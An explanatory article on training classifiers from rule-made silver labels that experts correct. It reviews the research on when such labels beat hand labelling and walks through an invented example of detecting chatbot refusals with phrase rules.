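# Training Models on Rule-Based Silver Labels Refined by Experts: Benefits, Biases and Error Propagation

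## What silver labels are and how they become a trained model

Silver labels are training labels that an automatic procedure, often a set of written rules, assigns to data without a person checking each item. People use them to train classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes, such as e-mails into spam and not spam or X-rays into normal and abnormal. A classifier learns from a collection of items labelled with their classes. A training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, in the hope that it will also classify unlabelled items correctly.

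Labelling is usually the expensive part of building a model. According to *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), deep learning models need tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples, and only trained specialists can label items such as scientific papers or medical images. Class definitions also tend to change during a project, and much of the labelling then has to be redone. A written rule labels a million items as easily as a hundred, and its author can change it and run it again the same day, but some of its labels are wrong.

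### Gold, silver and bronze

A gold label is one that a qualified person assigned after examining the item, with any disagreement between labellers resolved. Definitions of silver labels vary. Crossland, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), who searched the astronomy literature for new measurements in *Towards Machine-assisted Meta-Studies*, call a dataset silver when heuristics (rules of thumb) assign its labels. In *CroissantMiner* (2026), silver labels are language model outputs that no human reviewed. Hong, Nelson and Williamson (2026), in *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings*, use the term for data from patient records, such as the number of times a diagnosis code appears, that stand in for an expert's reading of the chart. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) classes as silver any labels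 that an organisation's everyday systems produce, including automated tags.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) adds a third grade, bronze, for the output of heuristics, dictionaries and weak models. It reserves silver for labels that have high confidence but no exhaustive human checking, such as those from a consensus of annotators or a highly reliable automatic procedure. On that scale most rule-made labels are bronze, and calling them silver slightly overstates their quality. Using silver more loosely is convenient, provided one asks each time what made the label and whether anyone looked at it.

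Human correction can turn silver labels into gold ones. In *AI- and HPC-enabled Lead Generation for SARS-CoV-2* (2021), a simple rule marked any word in a set of coronavirus papers as a drug if the word also appeared in a drug database. Reviewers then removed the false hits and added the misses, and the paper calls the corrected paragraphs gold. That is fair if the reviewers really read each paragraph, but a pre-filled label that a reviewer accepts after a glance is still silver.

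### An invented example, and four measures

Suppose a team wants to detect whether a chatbot refused a request. It has 10,000 replies, of which 3,000 are refusals, though the team does not know that number. It writes rules that match stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". When a reply contains a rule's phrase, called its trigger, the rule fires and labels the reply a refusal. If no rule fires, the team treats the reply as not a refusal.

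Suppose the rules catch 80% of the refusals and wrongly flag 5% of the other replies. The counts are then:

| Invented example | Silver label: refusal | Silver label: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly a refusal | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Truly not a refusal | 350 | 6,650 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,750 | 7,250 | 10,000 |

The rules therefore give 2,750 responses a silver label of refusal and get 950 labels wrong, missing 600 refusals and falsely marking 350 other responses as refusals. They might miss a response that politely changes the subject, or falsely mark one that opens with "I'm sorry, I can't be certain" and then answers in full.

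Two kinds of reply in the invented set need human review. In borderline cases, the chatbot complies in part by explaining the principle but leaving out the quantities, and sensible readers will disagree over whether that is a refusal. In technical cases, only a specialist can judge the substance. A reply about a laboratory procedure may look complete to a layperson but omit the step that makes the procedure work.

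Precision is the share of items with a given label that are labeled correctly. For the invented refusals it is 2,400 out of 2,750, or 87%. Recall is the share of the true cases that the rules found, here 2,400 out of 3,000, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 83% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a rule with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average is 55%.

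Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for chance. If *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each set uses each class, then kappa is (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). The invented silver labels agree with the truth on 90.5% of replies. Chance agreement would be 59%, because most replies are not refusals according to both the silver labels and the truth, so kappa is 0.77. A rule that labelled every reply "not a refusal" would agree with the truth on 70% of replies but have a kappa of 0.

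Kappa can also stay close to raw agreement when chance agreement is low. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), automatic labels for a client's main need matched a careful human reading on only 68.8% of 250 notes. Chance agreement was 11.9%, so kappa was (0.688 − 0.119) ÷ (1 − 0.119) = 0.646, not so far below the kappa for the invented rules. One author did all the reading, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed on the same notes.

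### Where the method comes from

The name comes from biomedical text mining. Researchers needed texts with every gene, drug or disease marked, but hand-marked collections contained a few thousand documents at most. *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities* (2010) proposed merging the output of several automatic systems instead. The project ran four systems, most of them based on dictionaries, over 150,000 abstracts and kept a marking when at least two systems agreed on it.

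*Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) reported that the two best classifiers trained on the CALBC corpus reproduced its labels with an average F1 of about 85%, better than any of the four systems that had built it. This score measures agreement with the silver labels themselves, so a model that had learned the dictionaries' shared mistakes would also score well. *Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII* later called the quality of the corpus unclear because there was no gold standard to check the systems against.

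Rules written for training have a separate origin. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) traces them to distant supervision, in which a researcher labels data with one heuristic, typically a match against a database of known facts, and treats the labels as free of error. If the database lists a gene as a cause of a disease, every sentence that names both becomes a positive example, even one reporting that the link failed to replicate.

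*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) replaces the single heuristic, assumed to be error-free, with several rules that can be wrong. The user writes the rules, which may overlap, contradict one another or abstain, meaning that they return no label because they do not apply. For the gene and disease task, the paper sketches three rules: a database lookup that is accurate but covers few sentences, a text pattern that covers many sentences less accurately, and a hybrid of the two. The method assumes each rule has two unknown probabilities, one of labelling an item and another of being right when it does. Rules that are mostly right tend to agree with one another, so the method can estimate these probabilities without gold labels from how the rules agree over many unlabelled items. In tests on genomics, pharmacogenomics and news text, the approach beat distant supervision by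 an average of 2.34 F1 points, a modest gain, though its main attraction was that it saved labour.

### From rules to a trained model

Silver labelling starts with rules, which researchers call labelling functions. Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, define a labelling function broadly, as any function that takes an item and returns a label or abstains. Keyword and pattern rules are the most common. Others look items up in a database or reuse a model built for a related task, and researchers can even treat each crowd worker as a rule. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) describes labelling functions as cheap and often highly unreliable. Rule writers usually work with a small sample of items, the development set, to see which phrases occur.

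Next the team runs every rule on every unlabelled item. The result is a table with a row for each item and a column for each rule. Most of it is empty because rules tend to have low coverage, which is the share of items a rule labels. When Ratner and colleagues wrote 33 rules to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease, each item received 1.8 labels, or votes, on average. Two rules conflict when they give an item different labels, so the team has to combine the votes into one label or one probability. It can do this by majority vote or with a label model, which weights the rules by their estimated accuracy.

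Experts then correct some of the labels. How much this helps depends on whether they have a way to find the wrong ones. Scarinci and colleagues had 12,726 labelled product descriptions and a panel of 21 language-model judges (seven models, three prompts each). An expert reviewed only the 11.1% of cases in which the panel's majority contradicted the existing label. About two thirds of those labels were wrong, against an estimated 2.4% of the rest, and the review raised estimated accuracy from 90.5% to 97.9%. The original labels came from a text-generation pipeline, not written rules, and the panel identified which ones to review. A team with a few phrase rules and no panel should not expect the same benefit from expert review. Scarinci and colleagues still call the corrected labels silver, since no human had looked at most of them.

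Finally, the team trains a model on the labels and tests it on a gold test set, which contains items with gold labels that the team uses only for testing.

Expert correction can also come after training, in a loop. Maurischat, Bešinović and Färber (2026), in *LP Mining with LP2Graph*, use such a loop to sort published optimisation models for train rescheduling into types. Their rules label the unambiguous cases and abstain on the others, and a classifier trained on the rule-labelled cases then labels the rest. If the classifier is confident and no rule contradicts it, the label stands. If its confidence is low or it conflicts with a rule, a person decides, and anything in between waits for the next round. All the accepted labels go back into the training data and the loop repeats. Because this can return the classifier's own errors to it as training examples, the design includes re-scoring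 a human-labelled gold set after every round and rolling back if precision has dropped. The paper documents how people now build such a pipeline but gives no accuracy figures yet.

### Why not just use the rules?

Sometimes the model has to run where the rules cannot. Ratner and colleagues wrote rules that read radiologists' text reports, then used the resulting labels to train a model that takes only the X-ray image as input. The model scored 72.0 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking, against 76.2 for one trained on hand-made labels. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) gives another example, a model that must run on a small device or in a fast path that does not call the rules.

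The more common reason is coverage, because a rule cannot label an item that lacks its trigger. A model trained on the rule's labels also learns other words that tend to appear with the trigger, and can use them when the trigger is missing. For example, all 33 rules in the chemical and disease task abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration," but the trained model correctly identified it as a case of a chemical causing a disease.

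One sentence proves little, but Ratner and colleagues also compared the combined rules with the trained model on four text tasks. All figures are percentages:

| Task | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | Rules: F1 | Model: precision | Model: recall | Model: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in abstracts | 78.6 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 87.0 | 39.2 | 54.1 |
| Pain locations in patient notes | 77.1 | 72.9 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 81.4 |
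| Chemicals causing diseases | 52.3 | 30.4 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 54.3 | 45.3 |
| Married couples in news | 53.5 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 61.6 | 54.2 |

Recall rose by an average of 43% in relative terms, and nearly all of the gain came from the two tasks on which the rules had found the least. On the married couples task, the model was slightly worse than the rules on every measure. On the chemicals and diseases task, it gained recall but lost a lot of precision, which would be a worse result for anyone more concerned about false positives than missed cases.

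The theory does not explain these gains. Ratner and colleagues proved in 2016 that, with a fixed number of rules, the trained model's error shrinks with more unlabelled items at the same rate as it would with more hand-labelled ones. But the proof assumes that an item's features reveal nothing about its class beyond what the rules' votes already show. For the invented chatbot replies, this would mean that when a reply has no stock phrase, nothing in its wording helps to tell a refusal from an answer, so no model could do better than guessing. If a model does do better on such replies, the assumption is false, and the evidence that models will do better comes from experiments.

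The experiment closest to the chatbot case is in astronomy. Crossland and colleagues wrote rules that flagged a paper as reporting a new measurement if its title contained a word like "determination" and its conclusion contained a number with an uncertainty. Like the invented team, they drew their negative examples from the papers the rules had not flagged. They then trained a small neural network on only the abstracts, so it could not copy the rules' triggers. On a hand-compiled list of papers known to report measurements, the rules found 30% and the network 87%. That list had no negative cases, so it could not reveal false alarms. On 200 papers that one of the authors had classified by hand, the network had better precision than the rules (92% against 88%) and better recall (86% against 78%).

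The invented example would be a harder version of this for the model. Its training data includes the 600 missed refusals, labeled "not a refusal", and its input is the same text the rules are applied to, including the stock phrases. The phrases are the easiest thing for it to learn, and the tendency to learn them is known as rule bias. The team could leave replies without a trigger out of training, but its rules only return "refusal", so it would then need other rules to supply examples of non-refusals.

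## When rule-made labels are worth using

Suppose the hypothetical team has 20 hours of an expert's time for its refusal detector. The expert could label replies by hand, which at a minute each would produce 1,200 gold labels. The expert could instead write rules, check what they catch, and use them to label all 10,000 replies. Or the expert could write instructions for a large language model, compare its labels with their own on a sample, and have it label all of the replies.

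All of these options require some hand labelling. The team needs a gold test set whichever it picks, a rule writer needs labelled examples to find triggers in, and nobody should trust a language model's labels without checking some of them. The choice is only about how to use the hours left after the first few hundred gold labels.

### The case for rules

Adding unlabelled data can improve a model without taking more expert time. Ratner and colleagues left their rules for finding pain locations in patient notes unchanged, increased the number of documents from 100 to 50,000, and gained 8.1 F1 points. Anyone can also read a rule and object to it, whereas hand labels come without reasons.

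Rules are also quick to update when a label's definition changes, but only if specific wording in the text identifies the cases the new definition covers. If the hypothetical team decides to count partial answers as refusals, it needs a phrase that marks a partial answer, and often there is none.

The usual evidence that writing rules is faster than labelling by hand is a user study from the 2017 work on Snorkel, the rule-writing software. Ratner and colleagues gave 15 biomedical researchers at a workshop 2.5 hours to write rules for finding married couples in news articles. For comparison, they split a set of crowd-labelled examples into 15 portions of about 2,500 labels, the number one person could produce in seven hours at 10 seconds a label. Models trained on labels from the participants' rules matched or beat models trained on these portions.

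The paper's main claim is that experts built models 2.8 times faster, a figure that comes from dividing seven hours by 2.5. It leaves out the time spent on instruction, which filled much of a seven-hour day. All the participants could already program in Python, and 80% rated their skill as intermediate or better. The task also needed no expertise, so the study is a poor guide to specialist work, where both labels and rules cost more.

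Ratner and colleagues also compared their rules with much larger hand-labelled sets. On the chemicals and diseases task, a model trained on hand labels had an F1 of 47.3, against 45.3 for the model trained on rule-made labels. On the married couples task, both scored 54.2. The training sets had 8,272 and 22,195 examples respectively, so the rules saved a lot of labelling.

### How many gold labels are the rules worth?

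Those classifiers started with little knowledge of language and needed thousands of examples. Later ones start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, and a few dozen examples can be enough to adapt it. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether silver labels still help in that setting. They had noticed that published methods for training on silver labels also used hundreds or thousands of gold labels for model selection (choosing the training settings and when to stop). Those gold labels could have been used to train the model directly.

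The study tested five methods on eight English datasets, covering news topics, reviews, question types, relations between terms, and names in text. Each method started from RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that can classify text but not write it. With gold labels for model selection, every method beat the rules it had learned from. With silver labels for selection, or settings picked at random, the methods did about as well as the rules or worse.

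Zhu and colleagues then trained a model only on the gold labels. With about 10 per class, it beat one of the best silver-label methods on three of the four text classification datasets. On the two relation datasets, it needed 10 to 20 per class to do so. For a task with two classes, 10 per class is 20 labels, or perhaps half an hour's work. Finding names in text took more labeling, with 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other. The silver-label method was clearly better only with fewer than five gold labels per class.

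A team can also train on the silver labels first and then fine-tune on the gold ones. The simplest way of doing this did as well as the elaborate methods. With 50 gold labels per class (500 sentences for the name-finding tasks), it gained less than 1% over gold labels alone on six of the eight datasets. Zhu and colleagues point out that label counts also leave out the difficulty of finding rule writers, who must know the subject and be able to turn that knowledge into code, and who are scarcer than people who can label.

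Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated the experiment and got similar results. Their list of the 2023 accuracies shows how quickly the advantage goes. All figures are percentages:

| Task | 5 gold labels per class: gold only | 5 per class: silver, then gold | 50 per class: gold only | 50 per class: silver, then gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 77.0 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 88.2 |
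| Film reviews (IMDb) | 70.5 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 86.4 |
| Other reviews (Yelp) | 74.0 | 84.0 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Question types (TREC) | 63.0 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Chemical relations (ChemProt) | 42.0 | 59.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |

Zhang and colleagues accept these numbers but argue that most of the tasks were too easy. The tasks have few classes, often of similar size, and most need no special knowledge, so a model can do well with few gold labels. The researchers therefore assembled harder tasks and measured the crossover point on each, the number of gold labels at which training on them alone matches training that also uses silver labels.

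Researchers can measure the crossover point by drawing larger and larger samples from a pool of gold labels and training three models at each size. The first trains on the gold labels alone. The second trains on the silver labels and uses the gold ones only to decide when to stop. The third starts from the second and fine-tunes on the gold labels. Researchers then test all three on a gold test set and plot their scores against the number of gold labels. The gold-only curve usually starts low and climbs faster, and the crossover point is where it meets the better of the other two.

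On the older tasks, the crossover was under 200 gold labels in four cases out of six. On two of the new ones it was above 1,000. These were Banking77, which sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types, and Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories. Here are the accuracies, again in percent:

| Banking77: gold labels | Gold only | Silver, then gold | Amazon31: gold labels | Gold only | Silver, then gold |
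|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 23.6 | 56.5 | 363 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| 125 | 37.8 | 66.7 | 726 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 | 1,451 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 | 2,902 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

The crossover point doesn't show how far apart the curves were before they met. On Banking77 the silver labels added 33 points at the smallest size. On Amazon31 the gold-only model never quite caught up, but from 1,451 labels onward the gap was under a point, and few people would write rules for 31 categories to gain that little.

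The label counts also omit the development set of 250 labelled examples that the rule writers worked from on each of these two tasks. The gold-only model never trained on those examples. On Banking77, silver training plus 250 gold labels scored 75.2%, but it used 500 gold labels in total, counting the development set, and the gold-only model scored the same with 500. A team would sensibly fine-tune on the development examples as well, which might bring the silver-trained model closer to 82.2%. So the true advantage at 500 labels is between zero and seven points.

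Some of the disagreement is also about whether to count labels in total or per class. A thousand labels spread over 77 classes is 13 per class, close to the 10 per class that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient on easier tasks. The total is a thousand rather than twenty because there are many more classes.

### What moves the crossover point

The number of classes matters because gold labels have to cover all of them. With 77 classes, 62 labels cannot include even one example of each, while a keyword rule for lost cards works from the start.

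Class imbalance has a similar effect. Another of the new tasks, Claude9, sorts sentences from online terms of service into eight kinds of unfair clause or none. Over 90% are "none", so a random sample of 200 contains fewer than 20 unfair clauses on average. Training on silver labels and then on all 200 gold labels gave a macro F1 (F1 averaged over classes, so rare ones count equally) of 58.2%, against 34.7% for gold labels alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.4% and 91.3%.

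Specialist content makes rules more useful when the specialist can put the knowledge into words. For example, a law student on Zhang and colleagues' team wrote the Claude9 rules from only 24 labelled sentences. However, the new datasets differ from the old ones in several ways, so the evidence can't separate the effects of these features.

The quality of the labels matters at least as much, and a little algebra shows why. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, write the error of a model trained on *n* gold labels as α*n*^(−β) + ε. Here ε is the error that no amount of data removes, α sets how bad the model is at the start, and β sets how fast it improves. A model trained on a huge number of silver labels has an error of δ + ε, where δ comes from the labeller's systematic mistakes and does not shrink with more silver labels. The two errors are equal when

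*n* = (α/δ)^(1/β).

If β is 0.5, halving δ quadruples the crossover point, so better rules can remain worth using for much longer. Zhang and colleagues roughly doubled one crossover point, from 800 to 1,600, by rewriting the rules for ChemProt.

Xu and colleagues tested this on three sets of medical images, with labels from a model that matches images to text descriptions. The crossovers were about 100 gold labels for tissue slides, 20 to 50 for skin lesions, and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. The skin task had the earliest crossover despite having eight classes, because the labeller was barely better than guessing on it.

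Past the crossover, adding silver labels made the results worse. On the tissue slides, adding 50,000 silver labels to 10 gold ones raised the ranking score (50 is guessing) from 57.9 to 84.6, but adding them to 5,000 gold ones lowered it from 97.0 to 87.4. Part of the drop comes from how Xu and colleagues trained: they mixed both kinds of label in one pool and weighted each kind by its size, so the silver labels outweighed the gold. Training on silver first and gold last avoids much of the problem, and Zhu and colleagues found that other ways of combining the two did considerably worse.

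Xu and colleagues derive a simple test from the formula, which is to add silver labels only if a model trained on the gold labels alone scores below the silver labeller on validation items (gold-labelled items kept for such choices). The test correctly predicted whether silver labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 comparisons, including all 30 in which the difference was statistically clear. It was less reliable with only 10 or 20 gold labels, because the scores then vary a lot.

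Average performance can also improve while one class gets worse. On the X-rays, silver labels improved the average at first but lowered performance on the "no finding" class from the smallest size tested. That class makes up more than half the images.

### Reusing rules

Third, Zhang and colleagues object that the older comparisons ignored reuse. Their example is MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, each in 52 languages. They had English rules for sorting the requests into 18 types. To get silver labels for Chinese and Japanese, they machine-translated the requests into English, ran the English rules on the translations, and applied the resulting labels to the original texts. They then trained a model for each language.

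The crossover was above 1,000 gold labels in both, without any new rules. For Norwegian, Zhang and colleagues simulated having only a fifth of the data and filled the gap with translated English examples, and the crossover was above 1,500. They acknowledge that the one-to-one match between languages makes the method look better than it would in practice, because real users in different countries ask for different things. Translating hand-labelled English examples would also transfer labels to a new language, so the method's advantage is largest for a team that already has rules but no large set of gold labels.

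### Language models as labellers

Few studies have compared labelling by hand, writing rules and combining the two. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did so with 36 people, nine to a group. One group labelled by hand, another wrote rules in Snorkel, and a third used a hybrid tool in which people build rules by filling in forms, the software picks out uncertain items for review, and a language model suggests labels and new rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo also labelled the same data by itself.

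On 370 restaurant reviews, hand labelling, the hybrid and GPT-3.5 Turbo ended with similar accuracy, clearly ahead of the Snorkel group. On 10,000 tweets, the hybrid reached 85% accuracy much faster than the others, and the group that reused its rules from the restaurant task reached high accuracy quickly. This is decent evidence for hybrids at scale, though all the participants had a computer science background and sorting text into positive and negative is one of the easiest labelling tasks.

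Language-model labels are now cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 25,000 of them cost $29. For three of the four starting models, classifiers trained on these labels beat classifiers trained on $316 of human labels. However, the classifiers trained on language-model labels made their errors with higher confidence, which makes the errors harder for reviewers to find.

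Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, got the opposite result. They had 1,497 tweets labelled by experts and 11,451 labelled by Llama 3.3, an open language model, and the classifiers had to pick out tweets about concrete threats. The figures are F1 scores in percent:

| Starting model | Human labels only | Language-model labels only | Both, pooled |
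|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

All four models did better when trained on human labels than on language-model labels alone, and combining the two helped only SecRoBERTa. With equal numbers of labels, the models trained on human labels scored about three points higher, so the larger number of language-model labels made up for only part of the difference.

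The most likely reason for the opposite results is the quality of the human labels. Two cybersecurity experts labelled each tweet, agreed closely (kappa 0.89), and dropped the 103 tweets they disagreed on. Hate speech is a much more contested category. Dropping the disputed tweets also removed the hardest cases from the test set, so all the scores in the table are probably a little high.

The language models cost under $0.70 in total, but Kurniawan and colleagues also used 1,000 tweets that people had already labelled to choose among three candidate models. Finding good wording also takes expert time. When Xu and colleagues reworded the descriptions that their image labeller used for skin lesions, up to 88% of its labels changed, and its score ranged from 53.9 to 67.1.

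Some classifiers have outperformed the language model that labelled their training data, by 5 to 9% on a measure of agreement with the true labels, according to the review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). There was little sign of this on the cybersecurity tweets, where the classifiers trained on Llama's labels scored 92.4 to 93.3 and Llama itself scored 92.3 on a different sample of the same collection.

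Language models can also write the rules. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a development set and asked it for keyword rules. On Banking77, GPT-4o's rules had higher coverage than the human-written ones (98% against 58%) but lower precision (62% against 81%). On the unfair clauses, their precision was only 15%, against 91% for the human-written rules. GPT-4o also did poorly on the legal and chemical tasks when it labelled the examples itself.

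Other hybrids use a language model to check labels proposed by a simpler method. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposed every phrase that might name a dataset, and GPT-4o accepted, corrected or rejected each one. GPT-4o rejected 145 of 203 proposals from one type of document. After training on the cleaned labels and some synthetic examples, the small model reached 74.1% precision and 70.5% recall on 1,706 gold passages. The study did not compare this method with rules or hand labels, so it shows that the method works but not that it is a better use of time than either.

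In *SALUS* (2026), rules and language-model agents look for wrong answers in a benchmark that pairs questions with database queries. The system combines evidence from the queries' results, their structure, and their fit to the question. Removing any one kind of evidence lowered F1, by up to 4.4 points, on 298 tasks that people had checked. Rules that take little compute can therefore still help when a language model does most of the checking.

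### What stronger models change

Both sides of the dispute trained small models of the RoBERTa and BERT type, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Stronger models should need fewer gold labels. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that reached 85.9% on the news topics with four labelled examples in total, while their own best silver-label method needed 20 gold labels to reach 84.2%.

Better pre-training (general training on text before the task) also makes silver labels less harmful. Zhu and colleagues found that versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on only 1 or 10 million words soon copied the rules' mistakes, while the full version, pre-trained on 100 billion, did better than the rules early in training. Making the model larger does not seem to help by itself. Xu and colleagues trained image networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters, and the silver labels limited all of them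 to scores between 84.1 and 86.5.

The bigger change is that strong language models can now compete with rules as labellers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are well behind the best models of December 2026, so these comparisons probably understate what current models can do, especially on legal and chemical text. For ordinary text tasks with a few thousand items, the case for rules is weaker than when Zhang and colleagues wrote.

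Rules keep their advantage at very large scale. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes a type of search model that needs hundreds of millions of training examples. Its builders combined rules with a small gold set that took a few hours to label. Labeling 100 million examples with a language model would cost about $116,000 at the TikTok study's price per label, or about $6,000 at the cybersecurity study's, while running rules on them costs almost nothing. Rules also suit criteria about form, such as whether a record contains a certain code, and teams that have to show an auditor exactly why an item got its label.

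### A decision procedure

The numbers below are rough judgements.

1. Label about 400 items by hand, with two people on some of them. If the two often disagree, fix the definition before doing anything else. Keep 200 as a test set, 100 for validation and 100 for training.
2. Train a model on the 100, and have a strong language model label the validation items. If either is accurate enough, stop there.
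3. If neither is, label another 100 or 200 and see how much the gold-only model improves. If it is still climbing quickly, carry on labelling.
4. Try rules if there are many classes or rare ones, if there are millions of items, or if the definition will keep changing. Set a limit on the hours.
5. Train on the silver labels, then fine-tune on the gold ones. Keep the silver labels only if this beats the gold-only model on the validation items, class by class, by more than the same hours of hand labelling would have done.

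Rules are a bad idea when the whole dataset is small enough to label in a day or two, when the distinction depends on meaning and no word or pattern marks it, or when nobody available can both judge the items and write the code. They are also a bad idea when a team cannot get any gold labels, since it needs them to choose between models and to detect poor performance.

By this procedure, the hypothetical team should start with hand labeling, because it has only two classes and 10,000 replies, and 30% of the replies are refusals. Rules would make sense if it had to label millions of replies a month, or if its definition of a refusal changed with every new product policy.

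## Writing the rules and checking them

The hypothetical team's chatbot has become popular, and the team has millions of replies to sort each month, so writing rules is now worth the effort. The team starts by hand-labelling a development sample, drawn at random from the replies it wants to label and kept separate from the gold test set.

The right sample size depends on how many examples of each class it would include. A sample of 250 replies would include about 75 refusals, enough to show the common wordings, but a class that makes up 1% of the data would appear only two or three times. The team could find more examples of a rare class by searching for likely words, but those examples would all contain the search words, so it shouldn't use them to measure how well its rules work.

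Next, someone who knows the subject goes through the sample class by class and points out the features that indicate each item's class, and someone who can program turns each pattern into a rule. Zhang and colleagues wrote several rules per class this way. They then computed coverage and conflicts, which requires no labels, and measured accuracy on a separate labelled set. Snorkel AI's *creating good labeling functions*, a vendor's guide, recommends starting with one rule per class that is both accurate and broad, training a first model, and using its errors to decide which rules to write next.

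### Kinds of rule and what they miss

Keyword rules are the easiest to write, but they match a word regardless of its context. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that labelled Amazon reviews positive if they contained "star" or "stars", including "one star" reviews. Another rule labelled reviews negative if they contained "money", including one in which the buyer called a pool the best money they ever spent.

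Keywords also can't show how the things in a sentence relate to each other. A rule that looks for "cause" can't tell "A causes B" from "A causes C", as Guan, Chen and Koudas (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* For such tasks they use regular expressions, patterns that can contain gaps and variants, such as "A-induced B", where A can be any chemical and B any disease.

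A regular expression can still match a word without capturing the meaning of the sentence. Williamson, Cronkite and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing*, looked for cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, by counting words that begin with "anaph" in patients' notes. The pattern matches "anaphylaxis" and "anaphylactic", but it also counts "no sign of anaphylaxis", because they did not exclude negated mentions.

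They trained models on labels from this rule and two similar text-based ones. The models' ranking scores were 87 to 93 in one health system but only 51 to 60 in another, little better than guessing. It made little difference which system's data the models had learned from. The scores probably differed because the first system's notes came from outpatient visits and messages, often following up on the reaction, while the second had all the hospital notes, in which the reaction was often a side issue. So a team that borrows a rule has to check it on its own data.

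Dictionary rules look for any term on a list. Williamson and colleagues used a medical vocabulary that groups different names for the same condition, so one rule covered them all. Such a list misses slang and new names, and terms with two meanings cause false matches. Database look-ups similarly miss facts newer than the database.

Threshold rules turn a number into a label. The hypothetical team could label every reply under 100 characters as a refusal, but then "Yes, Paris is the capital of France" would be labelled a refusal. Items close to the cut-off are the most likely to get a wrong label.

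A rule can also reuse a model built for another task. In Snorkel's introductory tutorial, which classifies YouTube comments as spam or genuine, one rule uses a general-purpose sentiment model to label very positive comments genuine. It covers only 3.5% of comments. A second rule, which labels opinionated comments genuine, covers 35.7%, but the tutorial warns that it may have many false positives.

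For images, the only practical way to write rules may be to build them from objects that existing models detect. *HEPHA*, a labelling tool by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), does this by inferring rules from a few labelled images, such as "a conference room has at least one table and no cabinet". If the detector misses the table, the rule fails too. Experts can edit the rules by dragging blocks, without programming. Sixteen participants reached 87 to 91% accuracy in 13 to 17 minutes per task, though a version without rule editing was about six minutes faster.

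### Three rules for refusals

The hypothetical team writes these rules, each of which abstains on everything else:

- Rule A labels a reply a refusal if its first sentence contains "I can't help with" or "I cannot help with".
- Rule B labels a reply a refusal if "I can't" or "I cannot" appears anywhere in it.
- Rule C labels a reply "not a refusal" if it has three or more numbered lines.

Rule B misfires on quoted text. If a user asks for a note declining a dinner invitation, the reply may contain "I can't make it on Friday", and the rule counts a helpful reply as a refusal. It also misfires on negated phrases, such as "It's not that I can't answer this, but it depends on your oven", when the answer follows. Rule C misfires when the chatbot declines and then lists three other places to look. Some replies also have curly apostrophes, which won't match the straight ones in the rules unless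 the team converts them first.

Here is how the rules do on the development sample of 250 replies, 75 of them refusals:

| Invented example | Replies labelled | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 40 | 16% | 16% | 1.2% | 97.5% (39 of 40) |
| Rule B | 80 | 32% | 18.8% | 4% | 72.5% (58 of 80) |
| Rule C | 70 | 28% | 4% | 4% | 94.3% (66 of 70) |

A rule's overlap is the share of the sample that it and at least one other rule both label. Its conflict is the share on which those labels differ.

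Rule B has twice the coverage of Rule A and labels every reply that Rule A labels, so the comparison depends on the 40 replies that only Rule B labels. Of those, 19 are refusals and 21 are not, so Rule B's extra labels are wrong more often than right.

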